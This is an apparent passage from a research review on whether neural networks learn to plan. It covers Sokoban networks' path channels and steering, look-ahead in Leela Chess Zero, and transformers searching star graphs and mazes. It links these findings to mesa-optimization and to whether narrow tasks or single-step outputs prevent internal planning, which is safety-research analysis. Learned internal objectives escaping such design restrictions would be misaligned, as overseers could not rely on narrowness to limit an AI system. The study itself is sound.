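Guez and colleagues (2019) judged planning by behaviour, and one of their tests was whether extra time helped the network. Making the trained network stand still at the start of a level raised its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy and measured a gain of 4.7% from six extra steps. On the levels it solved only with the extra time, the network without that time pushed its first box onto a target about four moves too early.

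Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the player often walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces the reward. Most of these loops start within the first five moves. Making the player wait six steps removed about 75% of the early loops, and when the researchers retrained the network with a low-penalty "wait" action, waiting replaced many of them. The loops seem to give the network more time to compute, and during training that time was evidently worth the lost reward.

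### What the probes found

Bush and colleagues trained a similar network, which solved 97.3% of new levels, and used probes to look for a plan inside it. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". The simplest probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square.

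Most squares never have a box pushed off them, so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only if a probe finds most of the squares with a given label and raises few false alarms. Probes of the network's middle layer scored 0.91 to 0.93 for the four push directions. Probes given only the corresponding square of the raw board scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the other, but this is a weak comparison because a single square contains almost no information about a route. When both kinds of probe were given a three-by-three patch, the scores were 0.93 to 0.94 for the network and 0.40 to 0.42 for the raw board.

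These probes are too simple to find a route themselves, so the network must have found most of it. It seems to store the plan more like a map with arrows on it than a list of moves. Probes for list-like concepts, such as "the action in three steps' time", did only slightly better on the activations than on the raw board.

The arrows usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, and Bush and colleagues watched these routes grow from both ends as the network ran. Routes appeared even when the researchers removed the player from the board. When a new wall blocked a route in the middle of a level, the network found a way around it. When the researchers opened a shortcut by removing a wall, the network sometimes kept to the old route.

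To test whether the arrows affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which one box could reach its target by a short route or a long one. The network normally takes the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route and, at the box's starting square, added its direction for the first push of the long route. The network then solved the level by the long route in 56%, 73% or 81% of cases, depending on the layer. Adding random directions of similar size worked in 4% to 32% of cases. In levels where the player had to choose between two paths to walk, the probe's directions worked in 90% to 99% of cases, compared with 28% to 34% for random directions.

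The researchers also made the network play better. They built 200 levels around the dead-end corridor, and the network solved none of them without extra time. It could solve levels it had failed once they inserted an arrow that sent the player into the corridor, or one that pushed the near box out of the way.

A related set of levels varied the corridor's length. To solve at least half of the levels, the network needed no extra steps when the corridor was two squares long and three extra steps when it was fourteen squares long. This increase would be expected if the network has to extend a route backwards from the far end before the route can affect the first push. There is no obvious reason why a rule that identified dangerous corridors immediately would take more time on longer ones.

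Planning appeared early in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. The arrows became readable in the same period that extra thinking time began to help.

Most of these interventions used simple, hand-made levels. Taufeeque and colleagues used a standard set of hard levels, where their box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Changing the box arrows redirected the network in 49.3% of cases on average. This rose to 82.5% when they counted an intervention as successful if it worked in any direction that did not obviously trap the box. Changing the player's arrows worked at best 20.7% of the time, which suggests that the network mainly plans the boxes' moves and works out the player's steps from them.

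### Path channels

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a 2025 paper from largely the same team, showed that the probes were unnecessary. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found 59 "path channels" that already map the directions of future moves. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means that the player will push a box right from there. Twenty of the path channels track box movements, 10 track the player's movements and 29 combine several directions. The other 37 channels mostly hold the next action, the positions of objects, or nothing the researchers could interpret.

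Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover steps about 10 to 50 ahead. The network needs both kinds because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel stores the later push until the player has made the earlier one, and then the network moves the stored push to the short-term channel.

The small board below is an invented example that shows how the parts work together, with the activations reduced to arrows. P is the player, O the box, T the target and # a wall. Walls also run all around the edge.

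```
    start            early            later            settled
    A B C D E        A B C D E        A B C D E        A B C D E
1   . . . . .        . . . . .        . . . . .        . . . . .
2   P O . . .        . + . . .        . + → ↓ .        . → → ↓ .
3   . . # . .        . . # ↓ .        . ↓ # ↓ .        . . # ↓ .
4   . . # T .        . . # T .        . x # T .        . . # T .
```

The only solution is to push the box right twice, walk around to the square above it, and push it down twice. Pushing it down twice at the start would leave it stuck at B4.

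The network first places arrows next to the important objects. At the box's square, B2, both "right" and "down" become active, as shown by the plus sign. At D3, "down" becomes active because a push down from there would put a box on the target.

Kernels then extend these beginnings. The forward kernel for "right" copies activation one square to the right, so the arrow at B2 produces another at C2. The backward kernel for "down" copies activation one square up, from D3 to D2. Other kernels link different directions, so a push right from C2 can lead to a push down from D2, and the two halves of the route meet. These turning kernels are weaker, so a route tends to go straight until something stops it.

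These kernels contain part of a world model, since they encode that pushing a box right moves it one square right. The network learned them without being trained to predict the next state of the board.

Meanwhile, the other route runs down from the box to B4, which has walls below and to the right. Walls put negative values into the path channels, and the same kernels that extend a route also carry them back along it. In the drawing, the x marks a square that these values have reached. The negative values weaken the arrow at B3 and then the "down" arrow at B2.

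The two directions also compete directly at B2, because each short-term path channel subtracts from the channels for other directions at the same square. This makes a small advantage grow quickly. A complete route to the target now supports "right", so "down" disappears.

Other channels turn the box's route into steps for the player and select the next one. The network then outputs "right". The next observation, which shows the box at C2, erases the arrow at B2. The rest of the route remains for later moves.

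### Testing the mechanism

The researchers tested several of these steps separately. On a board with two equally good routes, both appeared in the activations until one suppressed the other. When they removed the weights connecting "down" and "right", both routes stayed active. On a larger board with a dead end, they changed the negative values at a wall to positive ones, and the network drew a route straight through the wall. They made the same change at suitable moments in 512 levels, which stopped the neighbouring arrow from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower partly because those channels also use negative values for competition.

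A broader test measured how much the network depends on the path channels. The researchers erased the information that a group of channels carried over from the previous step, but still let those channels respond to the current board.

| Channels that lost their memory | Fall in the solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| A random 37 of the path channels | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

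The random group controls for the number of channels erased, since erasing 59 might do more damage than erasing 37 simply by removing more. When equal numbers were erased, losing the path channels still did about four times as much damage.

Editing the box channels made the player switch to a chosen alternative action in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% for the earlier probe. Editing the player's channels did so in 53.2% of cases, partly because those channels have no effect while the player is pushing a box.

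The account also helped the researchers fix a failure. The network had trained only on boards ten squares wide, counting the outer walls. On much larger boards, its arrows faded as a route grew longer, and the plan stopped after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the recurrent weights, which include the extension kernels, by a constant let the network solve a level on a 40×40 board. The constant is 1.4 in the paper's main text but 1.2 in its appendix, which shows the plan stuck in a loop on a 40×40 board at 1.4, so the exact figure is unclear. Scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well, which suggests that the account of how routes grow is incomplete.

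The researchers examined four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, to check that the mechanism was not an accident of one training run. These also had long- and short-term path channels, extension kernels and competition between directions. In the main network, this competition took shape after about 19 million of 2 billion training steps. All five networks share one architecture and one game, so their similarity is weak evidence about other kinds of network.

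### How much of this is search?

The network clearly looks ahead, because arrows for pushes many moves away affect its current move. It is less clear whether it also searches.

Bush and colleagues think a network trained only on Sokoban does plan, and they describe the process as a parallel search from both ends. In one of their examples, the network's early plan sends two boxes to the same target. One of those boxes can't reach any other target, and after a few more passes through the layers, the plan sends the other box elsewhere. This change is hard to explain unless the network somehow checks whether the parts of its plan fit together.

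Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively reached the opposite conclusion in 2024. They could not find a representation of how good each plan was. The levels on which the network needed more thinking time were not the ones on which the route-finding algorithm A* had to examine more positions. They saw plans change over time, but found no evidence that the network held several at once.

The later work on path channels supplied some of that evidence by showing that two complete routes can be active together before the network settles on one. But the network chooses between them crudely. The researchers started it with two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one because its arrows happened to arrive stronger. When the researchers left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, the network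 chose the shorter. It therefore normally prefers short routes because they connect first, and does not seem to measure their length.

This is still a form of search by the ordinary definition. The network produces alternatives, discards those that run into obstacles and selects one of the rest. But it works on pieces of routes instead of whole sequences of moves, and it evaluates them by little more than whether a route connects and how strongly. Some of its choices also look like rules of thumb. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, can make the network switch plans for no good reason, and the researchers can't yet explain how it decides when to switch from one box to another. These findings fit the prediction in *Clarifying mesa-optimization* that trained networks would share some aspects of textbook search without reproducing it.

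*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* goes further and presents the network as proof that mesa-optimizers exist. Whether the network qualifies depends on how strictly one defines an objective. The targets determine which routes gain strength, and the network's preferences differ slightly from its reward, which penalizes every step. But competition between routes meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer only if a route's strength counts as a score.

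### Which kinds of narrowness did not prevent planning

The network plays one game with one goal and outputs one move at a time, and it still learned to plan. A small output is therefore no guarantee against planning, and that is a problem for any scheme that hopes to keep components simple by letting each choose only the next step. The task was still broad in other ways, since the network saw 900,000 different levels and an early mistake could ruin a level dozens of moves later. (Guez and colleagues also trained networks on as few as 1,000 levels, and these solved fewer new ones.)

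The architecture probably made planning easier to learn. A kernel that extends a route by one square works everywhere on the board, so the network only has to learn it once. In Hubinger and colleagues' formula, this means search takes little optimization to learn. When Guez and colleagues replaced the grid-shaped memory with an ordinary list of numbers, the network solved only 74% of levels, and a network of this kind gained nothing from extra time.

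But recurrence may not be necessary. Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of planning in a network with 24 blocks of layers and no memory between moves. Its box routes became clearest around the tenth block and the player's path around the sixteenth, as if successive layers served the same purpose as repeated passes through the same layers.

It is less clear how much planning most Sokoban levels need. To select their medium-difficulty levels, Guez and colleagues trained a much weaker network, with one layer that ran once per move and no memory of earlier moves. It solved around 95% of ordinary levels. They used it only as a filter and did not study its internal computations, so it may have relied on heuristics or very short plans. Taufeeque and colleagues examined a one-layer network that kept its memory, and found a plan that was fairly accurate for the next few box moves but much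 less accurate for distant ones. If the weaker network did not plan, heuristics can solve most Sokoban levels, and the full network learned to plan even though most of its training levels did not require it.

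## Does a chess network look ahead or recognise patterns?

A chess plan has to allow for an opponent's replies, whereas in Sokoban nothing moves unless the player moves it. Strong human chess players calculate some of these replies, but they also recognise thousands of familiar patterns, so we can't tell from good moves alone which method a network uses. Most of the evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine usually called Leela.

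### A network trained on the results of search

The full engine combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a hand-written procedure that explores possible continuations and focuses on the promising ones. The network's policy output gives a probability for each legal move, and its value output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Jenner and colleagues left out the tree search and studied the policy alone, which has to choose a move in a single forward pass. A slightly smaller version of the network has reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess playing this way, far above most amateurs but below the best humans.

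The network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million weights. Leela has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, as a language model does for each token. Each layer has 24 attention heads, components that carry information between squares. The score for a move depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands.

Leela's developers train its policy to imitate the engine's tree search, rather than relying on wins and losses alone. For each position in the training games, the search visits some moves more often than others, and the policy learns to reproduce those proportions. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), which starts from a newer Leela network, describes this as supervised imitation of recorded search statistics. The Sokoban network was not trained on search results. Leela's policy could match the search results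 by learning which kinds of position lead to which conclusions, or by working out some of the lines itself.

### The squares of future moves

In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White puts a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. In the papers on Leela, each side's turn counts as a separate move, so the knight's move is first, the capture second and the checkmate third.

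The researchers filtered the puzzles using a weaker network with 390,000 weights. They kept a puzzle only if this network gave each of the player's winning moves a probability of 10% or less and Leela gave each at least 50%. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious, so that there was one future line to look for.

In the example, the altered board used for patching differed at h6, and patching h6 did the most damage in the early layers. In the late layers, g6 mattered most because the network reads the score of the knight's move from that square. Both results follow from how the experiment and the network work. Surprisingly, the most important square in the middle layers was h4, which the rook would reach a turn later.

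The same pattern appeared on average across the puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 had an effect large enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most damaging of the 61 squares with no special role in each puzzle had, on average, less than a third of that effect.

One attention head seems to carry this information back to the present move. A head has 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares, that determine how much information passes from one square to the other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, this head's largest weight linked the third move's landing square to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that weight to zero reduced the correct move's probability by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

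Other heads seem to compute which moves a piece could make after it arrives. The researchers found 78 heads whose connections follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from passing information out of the rook's future square, but left the link for the rook's move itself intact. Blocking the matching heads in this way for each type of piece caused a drop of the same size or larger in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or choosing a random square, had little effect.

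The probe that predicted the third move with 92% accuracy worked best after layer 12, the layer containing the head that carries information back, so the network probably uses the information the probe detects. The interventions show that the network uses information stored at the future square, and the probe shows that this information includes the move itself.

However, Jenner said in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* that the effects were often large where they appeared, but that some puzzles showed none. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often hurt performance, but so did other disturbances, and his team had no result in which adding a direction made Leela play a different move of their choice. The Sokoban researchers steered their network onto a route they chose, so their causal evidence is stronger.

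The selection of puzzles also limits the result. They make up only 2.5% of the original set, and Jenner wrote in a forum post with colleagues that the mechanisms were much less common in random positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent captures on the square where the player has just landed, usually to accept a sacrifice, compared with 47% of the original set. Most of the effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Leela clearly looks ahead in some sharp positions, but we can infer little from this about how it plays an ordinary middlegame.

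### Longer lines and second choices

Cruz extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the first move in most types of puzzle. A probe predicted the seventh move's square more accurately than the same probe did on an untrained network, but its accuracy was low. Cruz suggests that the seventh move is close to the network's limit.

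A network that runs each layer only once could plausibly have a limit of this kind. The Sokoban network can continue a route on its next pass, whereas Leela has to finish any line of moves within 15 layers. A commenter on Jenner's post pointed to a related result, that a DeepMind chess network's performance improves little beyond about eight layers.

Cruz also sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square, and found that the network handles the types differently. The head that carries information back from the third move matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves to a different square. It also responds to this arrangement later in a line, where it seems to carry information from the fifth move back to the first. This head matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head matters more when the line doesn't. In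 some types of puzzle, no single head has much effect.

These findings support both sides of the debate. A head that works at different points in a line is more general than a memorised trick, but one that depends on a particular arrangement of captures is much less general than a search algorithm. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

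To test whether Leela considers more than one line, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good first moves to which the network gave roughly equal probability. Patching the third move's landing square in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line. This shows that two future lines can influence one choice. It is consistent with the network comparing them directly but does not show that it does, because the probabilities of all moves must add up to 100%, so anything that weakens one option strengthens the rest.

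Jenner told Filan about a similar test, which the team tried on only a few puzzles and never published. Each puzzle had two first moves that led to checkmate. The network's estimate of its winning chances stayed high when the researchers disrupted one of these moves, and fell only when they disrupted both. A network that treated either mate as sufficient would behave this way. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines of play, but the team did not know how to find enough suitable puzzles for a systematic test.

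### The pattern objection

A commenter on the same forum post offered a different explanation for all of the original evidence. The network might have learned that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. It might then have learned exceptions. For instance, the move fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. The commenter calls this a multi-move pattern. Because the pattern includes information about squares that pieces will need later, disrupting h4 would disrupt the pattern even if the network never worked through the moves.

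On this view, look-ahead differs from pattern recognition in how well it handles new situations. A player who calculates can find a combination of a kind nobody has played before, because the same procedure works on any position. A network that relies on patterns needs examples of each tactic and its exceptions.

The critic tested this on composed chess problems, which people design to be hard to guess. Of 193,704 problems from the German chess composition association, 1,895 followed the normal rules, had a checked solution and allowed only one winning move. Leela chose the correct first move in just over half. The critic also looked at the value output, reasoning that a network which had found a forced mate should predict a win.

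| What the critic measured | What calculation would lead one to expect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on deeper mates | lower than on short mates | higher overall |
| Predicted winning chance, correct move chosen | high | about 40% |
| Predicted winning chance, correct move missed | clearly lower | about 30% |
| Predicted winning chance, correct move chosen but far behind in pieces | still high | close to zero |

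The critic concluded that deliberate calculation could not explain a substantial part of the network's strength, but acknowledged that the results would also fit a network that relies mostly on patterns and occasionally looks ahead.

Jenner replied that many of these problems were probably too hard for Leela, and that Leela often chose the correct first move because it looked natural, without working out why it was correct. Jenner's team had used the weaker network to remove such cases. The critic had considered a similar filter, but thought people would object to a test that selected the positions hardest for transformers.

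The comparison of short and deep mates is weaker evidence than it looks. The critic suggested that shorter problems have more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer later moves in which to show something clever. If so, the first moves of longer problems are easier to guess, and the comparison does not measure calculation alone. The winning chances are stronger evidence, because a network that had reliably worked out a mate and passed the result to its value output would not put its chance of winning at 40%.

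Jenner conceded that it was quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and that most of the network's weights probably store knowledge and patterns. Jenner also agreed that Leela probably does not contain a fully general algorithm that tries moves and assesses the resulting positions. The remaining disagreement was partly about whether patterns and look-ahead are separate. A network might learn that a bishop can block a rook's checkmate on h4, then extend this to the whole h-file, then to all rook mates, and then to attacks on a queen. Jenner saw no point on this scale at which pattern recognition turns into look-ahead, and placed Leela somewhere in the middle.

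The critic proposed an experiment that could distinguish looking ahead from recognising patterns. Researchers would train a network to predict both the best move and whether a position contains a forced mate. For one tactic, they would leave out the examples that teach the network to predict the mate, but keep those that teach the moves. A network that looked ahead could still follow the moves and discover the mate, while one that relied on patterns would miss it. Jenner expected the network to succeed if the tactic was very narrow, but was much less sure about a broad one such as all back-rank mates. They discussed this only as a thought experiment.

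Even if Leela is recognising multi-move patterns, it still meets the definition of look-ahead, because it represents the third move and relies on that representation. The pattern-matching objection is more damaging to the stronger claim that Leela has learned a procedure it could apply to any position.

### Solutions the network finds and then drops

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* showed that the network's final move does not always reflect what its earlier layers computed. The researchers adapted a technique called the logit lens, which converts the activations after any layer into a choice of move, skipping the later layers. They then had these shortened networks play one another and estimated their Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength.

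| Layers used | Elo rating in the tournament |
|---|---|
| None (encoded input only) | 351 |
| 6 | 993 |
| 12 | 1117 |
| 13 | 1356 |
| 14 | 1670 |
| All 15 | 2268 |

More than half of the total gain comes from the last three layers. On some puzzles, however, those layers make the answer worse. The researchers call these "forgotten puzzles", where an intermediate layer ranks the winning move first but the final output does not. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the full network to find the later moves once it was given the first.

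The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. About 46% ended in checkmate, and roughly half of those were mates in two, which even short look-ahead should find if it is reliable. When the researchers showed the network the position after each move, in 97% of cases its value output was higher for the winning move than for the one it had chosen.

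The researchers repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found look-ahead working much as usual, so a failure of look-ahead probably doesn't explain why the network dropped the solutions. The third move's landing square still had an unusually large effect. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Zeroing the single weight that carries information back from the third move still lowered the winning move's probability. In forgotten puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the second-to-last layer still ranked the winning move first, zeroing this weight removed the move from first place in 29.9% of cases. That suggests look-ahead helped produce many of the solutions the network later dropped.

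The network's early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, and its later layers increasingly favoured safe ones. The researchers found this by scoring moves with measures from an older version of the chess engine Stockfish, such as the safety of a player's own king and threats against the opponent's. To test whether this shift caused the errors, they steered the activations so that the network put less emphasis on countering the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. In a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering solved 519 more and lost 129 that the network had previously solved. Steering in random directions helped much less.

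The preference for safety is probably sensible in most games, where giving up a piece is usually a mistake. But the training target does not favour safe moves in these puzzles. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the winning move. Positions like these were probably too rare in training to correct the preference.

The researchers saw forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but tested the causes in only one. Even so, the finding weakens the critic's argument based on winning chances. If look-ahead can work inside the network and still fail to determine the move, it could also fail to reach the value output. More generally, a network trained on a narrow task might look ahead internally while its outputs resemble those of a cautious rule of thumb.

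### Parallel lines and deeper layers

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) splits a newer Leela network's computations into separately interpretable features. For each of the two highest-rated moves in a position, it identifies the 100 features that most affected that move's probability. The two sets overlapped by only 7.05% on average. The overlap fell to 1.63% when the network strongly preferred one move and rose to 13.7% when both moves started from the same square.

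Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning. The separation is consistent with a network that follows several lines at once, and is evidence against Leela only ever considering one promising move. But it could have a simpler cause, because Leela scores every move from the squares where it starts and ends. Two moves by different pieces would therefore use different features even if both scores came from rules of thumb. The overlap measures how separate the computations are, so it doesn't show how far ahead the network looks.

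In one of their examples, the network seems to rely much more on rules of thumb. White can give checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. When the researchers removed a white pawn on g2, which has no obvious connection to the mate, the probability of the queen's move rose to 91.7%. Switching off the feature that detects the pawn had almost the same effect. A network that played out the queen's move and checked whether the king could escape would not depend on that pawn.

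Better play might still come from looking further ahead. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, examined a related possibility in Maia-3, a smaller network trained to imitate human players. Maia-3 takes a player's rating as an input, so Litman could vary its level of play from beginner to expert without changing its weights. At each level, Litman removed each attention head in turn and calculated the average layer of the heads that mattered, weighted by the size of their effects.

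As the rating setting rose from 700 to 2500, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight moves that attack the king and queen together, and about half a layer deeper for the same kind of attack by a pawn, bishop or rook. Later heads with more specialised roles became more important, while an early head that all four pieces share contributed about as much as before.

Litman notes a parallel with research on human players, who plan further ahead as they gain expertise, but deeper layers need not mean longer plans. Quiet moves and blunders also moved to deeper layers. Checkmates in one, two and three shifted by similar amounts, and puzzles with very long solutions shifted no further. If the extra depth came from calculating longer sequences of moves, puzzles with longer solutions should have shifted more. It seems more likely that the higher setting brings in more specialised knowledge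 of how the pieces work together, although Litman did not test for look-ahead directly.

### What this means for the 2019 prediction

Hubinger and colleagues predicted that a plain network would need something like tree search to play chess well, and the studies of Leela support a weaker version of that prediction. A strong chess network does look ahead, at least in some difficult positions, and Cruz's results suggest that more than one line of play can influence its choice. Researchers still dispute whether this amounts to search, because no one has shown how the network evaluates its alternatives. Jenner told Filan that the team would ideally have found a clear search tree, but found only evidence that future moves matter. They could not tell whether the network works back from a desirable checkmate or considers each possible move and then its follow-ups.

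Leela is also an imperfect test of the prediction, which concerned networks that learn without search, because tree search produced Leela's training targets. Training on search results could make look-ahead either more or less necessary. A network might copy a search's conclusions most easily by reproducing some of its steps, but a huge supply of solved positions also makes it easier to rely on pattern recognition. The DeepMind network has a similar problem because it learned from Stockfish's evaluations. A fairer test would examine the internal workings of a strong chess network trained without any search.

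Even if Leela searches, it may not be a mesa-optimizer, because a mesa-optimizer needs an internal objective. Jenner thinks Leela could search without any internal representation of the aim of winning, by using knowledge that applies only to chess. Jenner also thinks the same machinery probably couldn't pursue a new goal if the network were given one.

The need for look-ahead in chess varies greatly from one position to another. The filter network, which is less than a hundredth of Leela's size, could solve many of the original puzzles. Nobody examined how it solved them, so it may have looked ahead a little too, but Jenner thinks pattern matching is enough for many of them. This suggests that restricting a chess network to quiet positions would reduce the need for look-ahead more than restricting its goals, since chess has only one.

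The task would probably have to be narrowed during training to stop Leela from looking ahead. Jenner guesses that Leela looks ahead to some extent in every position, because a circuit may be hard to switch off completely, and that in easy positions its heuristics determine the move anyway. Using a fully trained Leela only on quiet positions might therefore hide its look-ahead without removing it.

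## How many steps ahead can a network learn to search on graphs and mazes?

In a graph puzzle, the experimenter can set how far ahead the network must look, which is hard to determine exactly for a chess position. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links, called edges. The network receives the edges as a list of node pairs and has to find a route from one node to another.

### The star graph

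The simplest of these puzzles uses a star graph, which has a source node in the middle and several branches of equal length. This one has three branches of three nodes each:

```
      8 — 2 — 9
    /
  5 — 1 — 7 — 4
    \
      3 — 6 — 0
```

The network receives a list of edges in random order rather than the drawing. The list might be "7 4, 3 6, 5 8, 2 9, 1 5, 6 0, 8 2, 5 3, 7 1", and it comes with the source, 5, and the target, 4. The network then has to output the first node after 5 on the route, which is 1.

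Nodes 8, 1 and 3 each have one edge to the source and one edge leading outwards, and the node numbers are random in every puzzle, so nothing near the source shows which node to choose. The easiest method is to work back from the target, node 4. It appears only in the pair "7 4", so the route must pass through 7. The other pair containing 7 is "7 1", and 1 is next to the source. This is look-ahead, because a later node on the route determines the present choice, but it isn't search, because the network doesn't have to compare branches. A network would be searching if it followed all three branches outwards to see which one reaches 4.

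Without the last node of each branch, the target is 7. The pair "7 1" then contains the answer, and the network can output the number listed beside the target. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) left branches of length two out of their measurements in *The Depth Ceiling* for this reason. A network can solve these short stars perfectly without planning. The task has a short horizon but is otherwise broad, since there are a huge number of possible puzzles and any outer node can be the target.

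### Why ordinary training failed

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, introduced the star puzzle and trained several networks to write the whole route, such as "5 1 7 4". They used the standard method for language models, in which the network learns to predict the next token from the correct text so far. The networks trained on 200,000 puzzles and included GPT-2 Large, which had already learned from ordinary text, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. They fitted their training puzzles perfectly, but on new puzzles of the same shape they found the right route about as often as random guessing among the branches would, which is half the time with two branches and a fifth with five.

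The training method caused the trouble. When the network has to predict the 7 in "5 1 7 4", it has already seen the correct 1, so it only needs to find the other pair containing 1. It can find the 4 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. The cheat works for every step except the first, the only one that requires look-ahead.

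Once the network has learned the cheat, only the first node of the answer can still train it to trace the route, and a partly correct trace doesn't help it predict that node. Suppose tracing back takes five steps and the network could use any of ten operations at each step. There are 100,000 combinations, and one with four correct steps does no better than one with none, so training has no small improvements to reinforce.

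Two tests supported this explanation. When the researchers supplied a wrong first node, most of the networks followed that branch to its end almost every time, even though it didn't lead to the target. And when they trained networks to write the route backwards, as "4 7 1 5", even small networks learned the task. Reversing the output kept the graph and the route the same but removed the need to look ahead, because each node then follows from the one before by a single lookup.

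Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that next-token training would cause similar problems in richer tasks, such as writing a story whose ending depends on an earlier backstory. But Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showed that small transformers could learn the star task by next-token prediction after minor changes to the training. One change was to pick the target from anywhere along a branch instead of always using the end, and another was to mix branches of different lengths. Both leave the Clever Hans cheat available, so the cheat can't fully explain the failure. Frydenlund argues that the changes work because they break the task into smaller versions of itself. For example, learning to reach a target two nodes away teaches part of the procedure for reaching one five nodes away.

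None of these methods worked well on larger stars. Frydenlund also questions whether the difficulty has anything to do with planning. In one experiment, the networks first had to list the two ends of every branch, which involves no choice between branches. They found the right nodes but rarely matched them correctly, and only 4 of 80 training runs solved the task. The hard part seems to be following a chain of edges in one go. This is a fair reason not to call the task search, but a network that follows the chain to choose its first step is still looking ahead.

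### Searching from every node at once

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on more varied graphs, whose edges are one-way and never form a loop. They measured difficulty by how many steps a network must look ahead to tell the right first step from the wrong ones. That number can be much smaller than the length of the route. For example, if every wrong path ends after two steps, looking two steps ahead is enough, even when the goal is ten steps away.

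In the main experiment, the researchers trained a six-layer network on 883 million puzzles that required looking ahead 1 to 20 steps, with each distance equally common. They designed the graphs so that shortcuts would not help. The network solved at least 96% of new puzzles at every distance. Another network, trained on distances up to 12 steps, solved 96% of puzzles at 14 steps but only 67% at 16.

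To work out which method the networks used, the researchers changed individual attention weights to see which ones mattered, and used activation patching to find what information each important weight depended on. For each node, the networks built up a set of the nodes reachable from it. Each layer can enlarge a node's set by merging it with the set of a node already in it.

In the chain A→B→C→D→E→F→G→H→I, each node's set at first reaches one step, so A's set reaches B. Merging A's set with B's extends it to C. By then C's set reaches E, so a second merge extends A's set to E, and a third extends it to I. Three merges cover eight steps because the distance can double each time. The researchers found a complete series of such merges in 92% to 99% of puzzles, depending on the look-ahead required, compared with at most 5% in an untrained network. The trained networks often merged smaller sets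 than they could have, probably because they had more layers than they needed.

This procedure is closer to search than tracing back from the target is, because it works out where every available first step leads. It also does a lot of unnecessary work, since most nodes are irrelevant to the goal.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that doubling of this kind lets a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead. Six layers are enough for 9 steps and eight layers for 33. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

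Training often fails to teach a network to search larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on increasingly large graphs, up to about 50 nodes, and repeated each experiment from 14 random starting points. On the larger graphs, almost none of the runs learned the task within 236 million examples. Making the network about 67 times larger did not reliably reduce the number of examples it needed. Networks that were allowed to write out the search step by step still had difficulty as the graphs grew.

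### Three, five and seven steps

Xu and colleagues tested what a network can discover without easier puzzles to learn from. They trained each network on stars with a single branch length and asked it only for the first node of the route. Because it never wrote the rest, it couldn't use the Clever Hans cheat. They tried five branch counts, from two to ten, and counted a network as successful at a given length if it did clearly better than guessing with at least one of them.

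| Model | How it learned the task | Longest branches solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million weights | trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3-8B | fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | instructions only | 5 |
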